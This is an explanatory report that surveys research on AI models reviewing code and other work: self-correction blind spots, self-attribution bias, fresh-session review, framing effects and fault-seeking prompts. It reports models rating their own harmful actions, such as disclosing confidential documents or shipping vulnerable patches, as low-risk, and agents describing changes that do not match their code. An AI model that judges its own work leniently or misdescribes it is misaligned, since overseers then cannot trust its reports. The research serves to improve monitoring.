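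The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one of the outside positions significantly raised how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The best position in each of those 10 raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on maths rose from 53.3% to 93.3% when the copy was in a user's message.

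A second copy could help by drawing attention to the claim. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning, which raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points, too little to rule out chance. They also varied how the claim was presented to one model, Qwen2.5-72B. It rejected 16.7% of the false claims with the audit request alone, between 33.3% and 40.0% when brackets or a neutral tag set the copy apart, and 70.0% when the copy was a memory note. So separating the claim from the surrounding text helped, and giving it an outside role helped further. Replacing the audit request with a general reminder that earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help, and the model rejected only 3.3% of the false claims.

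The models' final answers barely changed. Often a model had worked out the right result but left the false claim uncorrected in its reasoning. Moving the claim would therefore do little for a user who wants only the answer. But a reviewer model's main output is a list of faults, so it matters a great deal whether it mentions the ones it could find.

Chen and colleagues call what is missing "addressability", the model's ability to treat a claim as a separate item that it can name and reject. This plausibly describes the behaviour, but they couldn't find the mechanism. Measurements of one model's internal state didn't predict which errors it would correct.

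Chen and colleagues also dispute the importance Tsui gives to "Wait", because a user's message containing the claim usually worked at least as well without the word. This doesn't refute Tsui's result, because they put "Wait" at the start of a user's message, where the claim was already presented as someone else's, while Tsui put it in the model's own turn.

In all these tests, the earlier conversation stayed in the context, so presenting the claim as outside text was enough to produce the gain without a fresh session. But Chen and colleagues knew which claim to copy because they had planted it. A user who doesn't know where the fault is would have to present the whole artifact.

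### Ratings of finished work

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to score finished work on a ten-point scale in three arrangements. In the same-turn arrangement, the model produced the work and rated it in one response. In the previous-turn arrangement, the work appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the new-context arrangement, the work appeared in a user message at the start of a separate conversation.

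Khullar and colleagues report testing ten models but list eleven. To test judgments of code correctness, they had the models write patches for real issues in open-source projects and used the projects' tests to determine which patches worked. When the models rated patches in a new context, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning they ranked a failing patch above a working one in only about 1 of 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.89 (about 11 pairs in 100) when the patch appeared in the same turn as the rating, and to 0.92 (about 8) when it appeared in the previous turn. The issues were ones that a weaker model had failed to solve, so the near-perfect figure may not carry over to other code.

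The ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct ones, so general leniency can't explain the fall. If a model added two points to every patch's score, the order would stay the same, and a team could compensate by raising the pass mark. Uneven increases are harder to correct. In a hypothetical case, a correct patch might score 8 and a wrong one 5 in a new context, but 8.5 and 7.5 in the same turn. A pass mark of 7 would reject the wrong patch in the new context but accept it in the same turn, where only a pass mark between 7.5 and 8.5 would separate the two.

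Models also gave patches with security weaknesses lower risk ratings when the patches appeared as their own work. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the disclosure of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 in a new context but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

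Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models a patch in a new context and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the origin. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The ratings changed much more when the patch came from the model's own earlier turn. Telling a fresh-context reviewer that the same model wrote the work should therefore not make it much more lenient.

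Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning didn't consistently reduce its bias either, Khullar and colleagues found. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but that study measured whether a model recovers from an error while it is still answering, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked the model to score a completed action. Training a model to backtrack could help it recover from errors mid-answer without making it a stricter judge of its finished work.

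### Testing a reviewer on its own output

A test is on-policy if the model judges output it has just generated, and off-policy if the output comes from elsewhere. Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's work, and found that the bias mostly appeared when a model rated its own. In the off-policy test of code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 even when the patch appeared in the rater's own turn.

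According to the caption of the ratings chart, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy test and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them in the off-policy test. The rater therefore changed as well, which makes those two AUROC results harder to compare. The wider comparison across models doesn't depend on that pair, and its results go in the same direction.

A convenient way to evaluate a reviewer before relying on it is to paste a fixed set of good and bad patches into the conversation and see how well the model tells them apart. This off-policy test would have given same-session self-review a score of 0.99, when its performance on the model's own fresh work was about 0.9. A team that set its pass mark from such a test could let through more faulty patches than it expected. To measure same-session self-review properly, the team has to have the agent produce the work and then judge it.

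The bias can occur even when the model didn't produce the work, as models also shifted their risk ratings in tests that used prewritten computer actions. But it isn't universal. In an off-policy test with essays on ethical questions, seven of ten models were harsher, on average, when the text was presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points kinder.

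Khullar and colleagues infer from the on-policy results that models somehow recognise their own answers, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Self-preference, a model's general liking for text it generated, can't be the whole explanation, because the same model rates the same text in every arrangement. A new context could remove the extra leniency caused by the text's position but leave self-preference in place.

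### Sticking with an earlier choice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, offer another possible explanation. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then let it choose again. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

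The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had no new information about the city. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people choice-supportive bias.

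A visible earlier choice influences a model, but the model doesn't just copy it and can still reject an obviously wrong one. In a separate task that only required picking the even number, the researchers showed a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and the model changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. The same model can therefore be too reluctant to change its answer when it reviews its own work, and too ready to change it when someone objects. This complicates sending a review back to the agent that produced the work, which could accept a false alarm merely because the reviewer disagreed with it.

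The latitude questions are much simpler than a code review, and they involve picking an answer rather than rating one. Still, they show that a visible earlier answer can make a model more confident without any new evidence.

### Why planted errors give different results

Tsui finds a large effect with planted errors, while Khullar and colleagues find the bias in code ratings mostly when models judge their own output. Tsui measures whether a model corrects an error unprompted, whereas Khullar and colleagues ask for a rating, so the model has to assess the work in every condition. A model might pass over a planted error as it completes its turn but still recognise it when asked about it.

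Finding errors and fixing them are separate abilities, as Tyen and colleagues' tests suggested, so the same models can rank differently on tests of judgement and correction. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model may have corrected more errors than it detected because answering again can replace an error that the model never noticed.

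Chen and colleagues asked for a check, used planted errors and still found a strong effect of position, which doesn't fit this explanation so neatly. The difference may be how precisely the request identifies what to judge. A model asked to audit the reasoning has to find the bad step itself, whereas a model asked to rate a patch is given the exact thing to judge. Perhaps position matters for planted errors mainly when nothing points the model to them, but matters for its own work even when something does. None of these studies tests that idea directly.

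The results for natural errors also differ widely. Tsui's models recovered from about a tenth of their own mistakes at best, while the models in Khullar and colleagues' code test separated their good patches from their bad ones almost perfectly in a new context. Tsui's models were much smaller and had to produce the right answer, whereas a rater only has to give the bad patch a lower score, which it can do without knowing how to repair it. Tsui's figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many faulty patches a current model would flag.

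### From short tests to long sessions

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They didn't test realistic agent sessions with many turns, or sessions in which software has compressed a long history into a summary. They also had few cases of a model taking a seriously harmful action unprompted. After an hour's work, an agent may have more reasons in its context to defend its choices, but it may also have seen failed tests that make it doubt them. Either could change the size of the bias.

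Their new-context arrangement also moves the work into a user's message and removes the earlier conversation at the same time. Chen and colleagues changed the role but kept the conversation, and their results suggest that the role alone can strongly affect whether a model names an error. For ratings of complete artifacts, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from each change.

The role also depends on how the reviewer receives the work. A diff that a user pastes into a new session arrives as a user message, while a file that a subagent opens itself arrives as tool output. In tests by Chen and colleagues, presenting the false claim as tool output raised the rejection rate by 73.3 points for Phi-4 but by only 3.3 for Llama 3.3 70B on maths. They attribute part of the variation to differences in how models' chat formats represent tools.

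Khullar and colleagues advise against monitoring an agent by asking it follow-up questions in the same conversation, even though such questions are easy to set up. They also take less computation, because the software can reuse the calculations it has already done for the conversation, while in a new context the model has to process the work again.

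## Does a review in a fresh session find more errors?

The most direct test is Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, which measured how many planted errors one model found when it reviewed the same artifacts under different conditions. A reviewer in a fresh session found about as many errors as a single self-review in the original session, and it raised fewer false alarms. The fresh-session reviewer reliably beat only a second review in the original session. Song published the experiment in March 2026 and later narrowed its conclusions. Nobody else appears to have repeated it.

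### Thirty artifacts, four kinds of review

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem that would arise in the intended environment, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one error made a function that counts working days include Saturdays, and another made a presentation script credit OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

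Claude Opus 4.6 also reviewed the artifacts. It reviewed each one three times with each kind of review, making 360 reviews in total. The table shows what the reviewer saw and how it scored, in per cent. Song averaged each measure over individual reviews, so F1 isn't exactly the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Review | What the reviewer saw besides the artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
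|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | Nothing | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The user's original prompt | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

On average, the artifact-only reviewer and the single self-review each found 1.4 of the five errors planted in an artifact. The artifact-only reviewer raised fewer false alarms (3.1 versus 4.2), so its small lead in F1 comes from precision. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. The reviewers found 40% to 50% of the wrong facts but only 9% to 18% of the problems that would arise in the intended environment.

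The artifact-only reviewer caught 40% of the critical errors, compared with 32% for the single self-review. The self-review did slightly better on major and minor errors. Only 30 of the 150 errors were critical, and Song didn't test these differences for significance, so the differences may be due to chance.

### What the revision changed

The first version of the paper concluded that a fresh review beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used only the first of the three runs, and the later runs looked different. These are the F1 scores for each run:

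| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Same session, one review | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

The artifact-only reviewer ranked first in run 1, second in run 2, and last among the three valid results in run 3. The first version wrongly stated that the ranking was the same in every run.

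While reusing the data, Song also found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output, and excluded the run. It was also the self-review's weakest run, so including it had made the fresh session look better by comparison.

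The revised analysis averages each artifact's scores over the available runs and adjusts the p-values for making three comparisons. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of review were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05. By that threshold, the artifact-only reviewer's lead over the second same-session review was significant (adjusted $p$ = 0.004). Its leads over the reviewer that saw the request (0.057) and the single self-review (0.26) were not.

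If Song had kept the excluded run, the last two values would both have been 0.043. The value for the comparison with the request-aware reviewer would have changed even though none of that reviewer's reviews did, because the correction takes the other comparisons into account. That result is borderline with or without the excluded run. The advantage over a single self-review is significant only if one trusts records that Song couldn't verify.

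With 30 artifacts and this much variation between runs, the experiment could easily miss a modest advantage, so a $p$ of 0.26 doesn't show that the two kinds of review are equally good.

### How much the second look shows

Even the result that remained after the revision depends heavily on run 1. The artifact-only reviewer scored 18.5 points higher than the second same-session review in run 1 and 2.5 points higher in run 2, but 0.2 points lower in run 3.

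The second same-session review also had a different task. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gives the prompt from the experiment's script. The prompt tells the model that it may have missed something and asks it to focus on parts it hadn't pointed out before. A model following this instruction may leave out real errors it has already reported, which would lower the second review's score.

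A user who asks for a second review keeps the findings from both. In run 1, the single self-review and the second review together matched 53 of the 150 errors. Pairs of fresh reviews matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song paired. These counts leave out false alarms, but they give little reason to think that two reviews in the same session find far fewer errors than two fresh ones.

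In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which used the same 30 artifacts, one fresh review found 52.9% of the errors and two found 62.0%, but the second review added about ten false alarms for each new error it found. Song suggests that a model under pressure to report something starts to invent problems once it has found the easy errors.

### Weak points in the design

Some features of the experiment could have hidden a real advantage. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced an artifact doesn't contain the reasoning behind its mistakes. Self-attribution bias appears mainly when a model judges work it has just generated, and a planted error may not trigger it. The script also pasted the artifact into a user's message for the self-review, which could have weakened the self-correction blind spot. (Song didn't record the prompts that the same-model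 sessions actually received, so this relies on the script.)

The effect of language is harder to predict. According to Song's revised paper, both kinds of fresh reviewer wrote in English, while the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean. *When Does a Second Model Help?* instead reports that 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews in run 1 were in English and that the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean. Writing in English might help the model reason. But the matching program compared the findings with Korean keywords, so it could have missed correct findings written in English.

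That program was crude in other ways. It gave a finding 3 points for citing the right line, up to 4 for shared keywords and 1 for the right error type. It needed only 2 points to count a match, so a reviewer could get credit for citing the right line even if it described the wrong error. Nobody checked a sample of the matches by hand. Nobody can recheck the same-model reviews against the model's raw output either, because another Claude session transcribed them into result files and the originals no longer exist. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified rather than known to be clean.

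The experiment also tested only one model, on short artifacts about software, so its figure of more than 70% of errors missed isn't a general limit on fresh reviewers. The follow-up used a Korean prompt and a matcher that handled Korean grammar better, and a single review found 52.9% of the same errors. Song credits the matcher for the difference, but the matcher can't explain why the new reviews also contained 9.3 findings per artifact instead of 4.5.

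Newer models do much better on real bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 developer-confirmed bugs from open-source projects and gave reviewer agents the code changes that introduced them. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. The reviewers could see the whole repository, and the study had no same-session condition, so it doesn't measure how much the separate session contributes.

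### The wrong names in the references

Song also used fresh sessions to check the paper itself. One session reviewed the draft without the conversation that produced it and reported 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the results tables. It missed that 7 of the 15 reference entries had wrong author names, including three with invented co-authors. Another fresh session, focused on the references, found the wrong names and three missing entries.

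Neither session included the author's conversation, so a fresh context wasn't enough to expose the wrong names. The most likely explanation is that the reviewer in the later session looked for them. This is one anecdote, and the draft had also changed between the two reviews.

Even then, Song's first published version falsely cited Tsui as finding that the blind spot rises from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks become more complex. Those figures aren't in Tsui's paper, and Song removed them after comparing every citation with its source. A reviewer that has only the draft can't reliably tell when a plausible figure is missing from the cited work.

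### Anchoring and long contexts

Song proposes that the conversation that produced the output anchors the reviewer, meaning that early information has too much influence on its later judgements. A model that has already explained a design choice would therefore tend to defend it. A long conversation could also make the review worse even if the reviewer had no bias towards the author, because models perform worse as their context grows ("context rot") and tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Song cites earlier studies for anchoring and long-context degradation.

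The experiment doesn't isolate either condition, because the fresh session changed both at once, and the artifact-only reviewer also didn't see the user's request. Comparing the single self-review with the fresh reviewer that saw the request comes closest to testing the effect of removing the conversation alone. The self-review scored higher, at 27.1% against 23.8%, although Song didn't test that difference.

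Song's explanation is that even the request might anchor a reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* offers weak evidence on this. When three models from other companies reviewed without the request, their F1 scores changed by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points. Song didn't test these changes for significance, and the largest falls to +0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

The experiment was unlikely to show long-context degradation, because each artifact came from a fixed prompt and the conversations that produced them were probably much shorter than the 50,000 tokens that Song considers typical of real work. The result could be different for an agent's session after an hour of edits and failed tests.

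If the conversation made the model overlook particular errors, a fresh review should find noticeably different errors from a self-review. Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 52.2% for two fresh reviews and 59.9% for a fresh review and a self-review. Fresh reviews overlapped with self-reviews at least as much as with each other, so changing the context made no visible difference to which errors the model found in this experiment.

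### Requirements and missing features

A reviewer that sees only the artifact can't tell whether it leaves out something the user asked for. *Sphinx* (2026), which presents a system for training reviewer models, argues that a good review needs the purpose of a change as well as the code, and that the purpose often comes from the change's description and linked discussions.

Song's results seem to contradict this, because the fresh reviewer with the request found only 13% of the planted omissions, while the artifact-only reviewer found 19%. But these results are weak evidence about features that the user explicitly asked for and didn't get. Song's model created the omissions by editing finished artifacts, so an omission could be an important tutorial step that the user never mentioned, and the request wouldn't help a reviewer notice it.

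Giving a reviewer the requirements can also cause false alarms. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which model reviewers overcorrected when they checked whether code met its requirements. In the invoice example, a reviewer who is told that customers must be able to download "an invoice" might complain that they can't download several at once.

Separating requirements from claims about the work helps the reviewer. From a requirement such as "Customers can download an invoice as a PDF", the reviewer knows what to check. "The site already handles logins" is a claim that part of the problem is solved, and the reviewer needs to check whether it covers this case.

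### The repository and its tests

Code outside the diff can show whether a suspected error is real, but more code doesn't always produce a better review. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests with three amounts of context. The smallest contained the diff and a short summary. The second added surrounding code, and the third also added an outline of the tests. Kumar scored the reviews from 0 to 1, mainly on whether they found issues that human reviewers had raised, with penalties for invented issues.

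All eight models scored lower with the fullest package than with the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for instance, fell from 0.190 to 0.122. On issues that depended on surrounding code, its score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when Kumar added that code, even though the extra material should have helped most with those issues.

The packages contained only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so long-context degradation can't explain the decline. Kumar thinks the models struggled to keep their attention on the changed lines. Alternatively, the added material may have displaced part of the change the models were supposed to review. Kumar aimed for the diff to fill only about 40% of a package with all the layers, and left out whole files when they didn't fit.

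The models also had no tools, so they couldn't look for anything that Kumar's program had left out. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that badly chosen snippets gave a reviewer almost no help, and favours agents that fetch code when they need it. The agents in Yang and colleagues' study worked that way. With the six frontier models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In most failures, therefore, the agent had found the code but not understood it.

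Even with access to the repository, the agents had more trouble detecting bugs that depend on code outside the diff. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. In one company's private repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible there, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The agents performed up to 25.5% worse on the private code.

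A reviewer that runs the code can learn things that are not in the diff or the author's account. In one case, Claude Opus 5 ran a video-downloading program on archived web pages and found that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. But the agents ran code in only 8% of their turns. Existing tests also need scrutiny, because Yang and colleagues warn that the behaviour a test specifies can mislead a reviewer. This could happen when the same agent wrote the test and the code from the same misunderstanding.

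### The author's explanation

An author's explanation can help a reviewer see why an odd-looking line is correct, but it can also lead the reviewer to accept a line that is wrong. In one change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a code comment and the change's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model that Yang and colleagues examined on this task endorsed the condition. They report only a few such cases, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. Each reviewer worked in a separate session but still saw the author's explanation, because it was in the comment and the description.

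Coding agents' descriptions of their own changes deserve particular caution. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies cases where the agent's description of a change doesn't match the code. A reviewer that trusts such a description could check the change the agent meant to make instead of the one it actually made.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) measured how framing affects reviews of the same code. Six models reviewed 247 files with known security vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such vulnerabilities. One prompt was neutral, and another firmly stated that the code was free of the specific vulnerability. The table gives the percentage of files that each model flagged as vulnerable under the neutral prompt and then under the reassuring one.

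| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Fixed files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 → 3.6 | 96.8 → 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 → 8.5 | 68.4 → 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 → 53.8 | 95.2 → 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 → 75.5 | 95.7 → 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 → 79.4 | 92.8 → 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 → 88.8 | 88.0 → 71.2 |

After reassurance, GPT-4o-mini reported almost no errors, while Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by only 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The newer Claude models were less affected than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the effect on current models is probably smaller than results from older ones suggest.

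The columns also show that the neutral prompt didn't produce good reviews. Most models flagged nearly every file, whether or not it contained the vulnerability. When Alexopoulos and colleagues read the explanations for the flags on vulnerable files, they found that 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 71% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's described an unrelated issue instead of the vulnerability.

Reassurance led Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to drop more flags from fixed files than from vulnerable ones, so their verdicts became more selective. The framing seems to have changed how readily these models reported a problem more than it changed their ability to tell good code from bad. This is still dangerous in a security review, where one missed vulnerability can do far more harm than several false alarms.

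This experiment put the claim in the reviewer's instructions, and a producing agent can do much the same when it briefs a subagent. Other irrelevant cues can also affect the reviewer's judgment. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that changes to the prompt shifted how two small models judged code, most of all when they judged tests. Text in an artifact or its description can also be written to steer a reviewer, so the reviewer should treat it as material to check, not as instructions.

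Song's follow-up tested giving the reviewer answers from a stand-in for the author. After an initial review, the model wrote questions, a separate session answered them, and another reviewer saw the artifact with the questions and answers. Its F1 was 30.3%, compared with 29.3% for a reviewer that saw the questions without the answers, a difference small enough to be chance. The stand-in had the artifact and the questions but not the original conversation, so it couldn't give the real reasons for a choice. The result therefore doesn't show whether those reasons would help or mislead a reviewer.

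The exchange did lead some reviewers to criticise the author's answers instead of the artifact. This happened in a pilot where the prompt asked the reviewer to check both. In one case, three of the four new findings were about the conversation. Telling the reviewer to use the answers only for reference reduced false alarms slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

A team can give different reviewers different information. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a system at the company GA technologies that starts three types of reviewer without the conversation history. One works from the source code alone, one consults outside sources, and one reads the team's rules.

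A team could also withhold the author's explanation until the reviewer has reported its findings. In the invoice example, the reviewer would start with the requirements and access to the repository, and would report the complaint about strangers' invoices before seeing any remark about logins. The explanation could then help dismiss the mistaken complaint about request limits. None of these studies tests that order.

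## Does telling the reviewer to look for faults help?

Telling a reviewer to look for faults makes it report more problems, and some of the extra findings are real. But in the experiments that also counted false alarms, false alarms usually rose about as much. The reviewer mostly became more likely to report a problem, without getting much better at telling faulty work from sound work. The instruction is most useful when something other than the reviewer's opinion, such as a test, decides which findings to keep.

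### Asking how the work could fail

To answer "How could this change fail, or how could someone abuse it?", a reviewer has to describe an input, a series of events and a bad result, which someone else can then check. It can answer "Is this change acceptable?" with one word, after checking little more than whether the code matches its description.

In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens only files inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name, which works for ordinary requests. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, pointed out that an attacker could get around the check with a similarly named directory. For instance, `/safedir-private/passwords` also starts with `/safedir`.

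Security engineers call a scenario like this an abuse case. Software designers often describe what a system is for in use cases, such as "a customer logs in, opens an invoice and downloads it". An abuse case is a similarly concrete sequence of inputs or actions, but one that someone could use to make the work do harm or break its rules. Writing abuse cases helps because requirements tend to list what users should be able to do and leave out what they must not be able to do.

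The invoice endpoint from the earlier example returns a document when it receives the document's number. A reviewer might try these abuse cases on it:

| Abuse case | What the reviewer tries | Evidence of a fault | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's number | Log in as Ana and request Ben's invoice | The server returns Ben's PDF | The server refuses, or Ana is Ben's accountant and may see it |
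| An expired session | Request Ana's own invoice with a login that has expired | The server returns the PDF | The server tells her to log in again |
| A repeated request | Request thousands of invoice numbers in a row | Every request gets an answer, even by the route customers use | The gateway blocks the requests after a set number |

A finding needs to include the request, the response and the rule that the response breaks. Without the rule, there is no way to tell whether Ana's access to Ben's invoice is a leak or a feature. The test also has to match real conditions. The gateway enforces the request limit, so if the reviewer sent its thousands of requests straight to the server, they would all succeed and the reviewer would wrongly report that there is no limit.

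The same approach works outside code. The evidence could be a counterexample to a step in a proof, or a passage in a cited source that contradicts a report's claim.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Suppose a team rewrites its review prompt, and the reviewer now catches 74% of faulty changes instead of 50%. The reviewer may have become better at recognising faults, or it may just be flagging more changes, faulty or not. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates these two effects.

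The theory assumes that each change arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty changes arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer complains whenever its suspicion passes a threshold. Let $H$ be the share of faulty changes it flags (its recall, if each change counts as one item) and $F$ the share of sound changes it flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

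$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. Discrimination, $d'$, is how far apart the two groups are. The threshold is $c$, and a lower $c$ means the reviewer reports faults more readily.

A cautious reviewer that flags 50% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones has a $d'$ of $0 - (-1.28) = 1.28$ and a $c$ of 0.64. An eager reviewer that flags 74% and 26% has a $d'$ of $0.64 - (-0.64)$, also about 1.3, and a $c$ of 0. The two are about equally able to tell faulty changes from sound ones, but the eager reviewer has a lower threshold for flagging. The table shows what each would flag, on average, in 100 changes.

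| Faulty changes in 100 | Reviewer | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cautious | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| 20 | Eager | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| 5 | Cautious | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21% |
| 5 | Eager | 3.7 | 24.7 | 13% |

If the new prompt had improved discrimination instead, the reviewer might have caught 74% of faulty changes while still flagging only 10% of sound ones. With 20 faulty changes, that would be 15 true flags and 8 false ones, and $d'$ would be about 1.9.

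A lower threshold can still save time if enough of the changes are faulty. With the invented figures from the first section (an hour saved per bug, five minutes spent per check, ten more per false alarm), switching from the cautious reviewer to the eager one saves about 70 minutes overall when 20 changes are faulty. When only 5 are faulty, the switch loses more than two and a half hours, because there are fewer faults left to catch and more sound changes to flag by mistake.

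Low precision can also exhaust the people who read the findings. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) says that curl, a widely used download tool, permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Language models fit this theory fairly well, though not perfectly. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to spot AI-written texts. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the threshold by 1.19 on average but changed $d'$ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Small differences in $d'$ shouldn't carry much weight, because the formulas above assume that suspicion varies equally in both groups, which may not hold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure for when it doesn't.

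### The same code under two questions

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an instruction to look for faults. They gave eight models the same code with two different tasks: "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" and "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". For C and C++, they used 435 vulnerable pieces of code and a harmless counterpart of each.

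Asking the models for violations rather than verification raised recall by an average of 19.6 percentage points. It also raised the false alarm rate, the share of harmless code flagged, by 18.3 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall rose by 16.9 points and the false alarm rate by 23.4. Most of the recall difference came from the fault-seeking wording. Compared with a neutral prompt, it raised recall by 16.1 points, while the verification wording lowered recall by 3.5.

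Shahriar and colleagues also tried other changes to the prompt, such as naming a senior or junior author, or reporting the result of an earlier scan. Recall and false alarms rose and fell closely together, with a correlation of 0.965, an effect they compare to turning a volume knob. Alexopoulos and colleagues' reassuring prompt lowered both.

Some of the additional detections may have been lucky. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable pieces of code only when the prompt said a principal security engineer had written them, and its explanation identified the real vulnerability in just two. The prompt changed the code's stated author, not what the reviewer was asked, but the result shows how a reviewer can gain recall without understanding more of the code.

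This test was hard for the models. Half of the code was vulnerable, and precision stayed close to 50% under every prompt, so the models flagged harmless code nearly as often as vulnerable code. A reviewer that can barely tell the two apart can't gain much from a better question. The models also had to explain each verdict in at most ten words, with no tools. An agent that can answer "how could someone abuse this?" by running an attack might benefit more, but Shahriar and colleagues didn't test one.

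### When a prompt asks for more criticism

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct code. They paired a correct program with a faulty one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement. In the shortest prompt, the researchers asked only for a yes or no. In a longer one, they also asked for an explanation, and in the full prompt they told the model to explain and fix the code if its answer was no.

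GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs under the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% under the full prompt. On MBPP, the full prompt eliminated almost all of GPT-4o's 19 wrong acceptances but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

GPT-4o gave its verdict before its explanation under every prompt, so writing the explanation couldn't have affected the verdict. The instruction to criticise the code was apparently enough to change it.

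Jin and Chen don't calculate $d'$, but the error rates they report are enough to calculate it. This table compares the shortest prompt with the full one for two models on the two larger collections.

| Model and tasks | Faulty programs rejected (%) | Correct programs rejected (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 97.6 → 99.4 | 26.2 → 36.0 | 2.61 → 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 93.4 → 94.6 | 58.5 → 62.3 | 1.29 → 1.29 |
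| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 91.5 → 94.5 | 25.6 → 34.1 | 2.03 → 2.01 |
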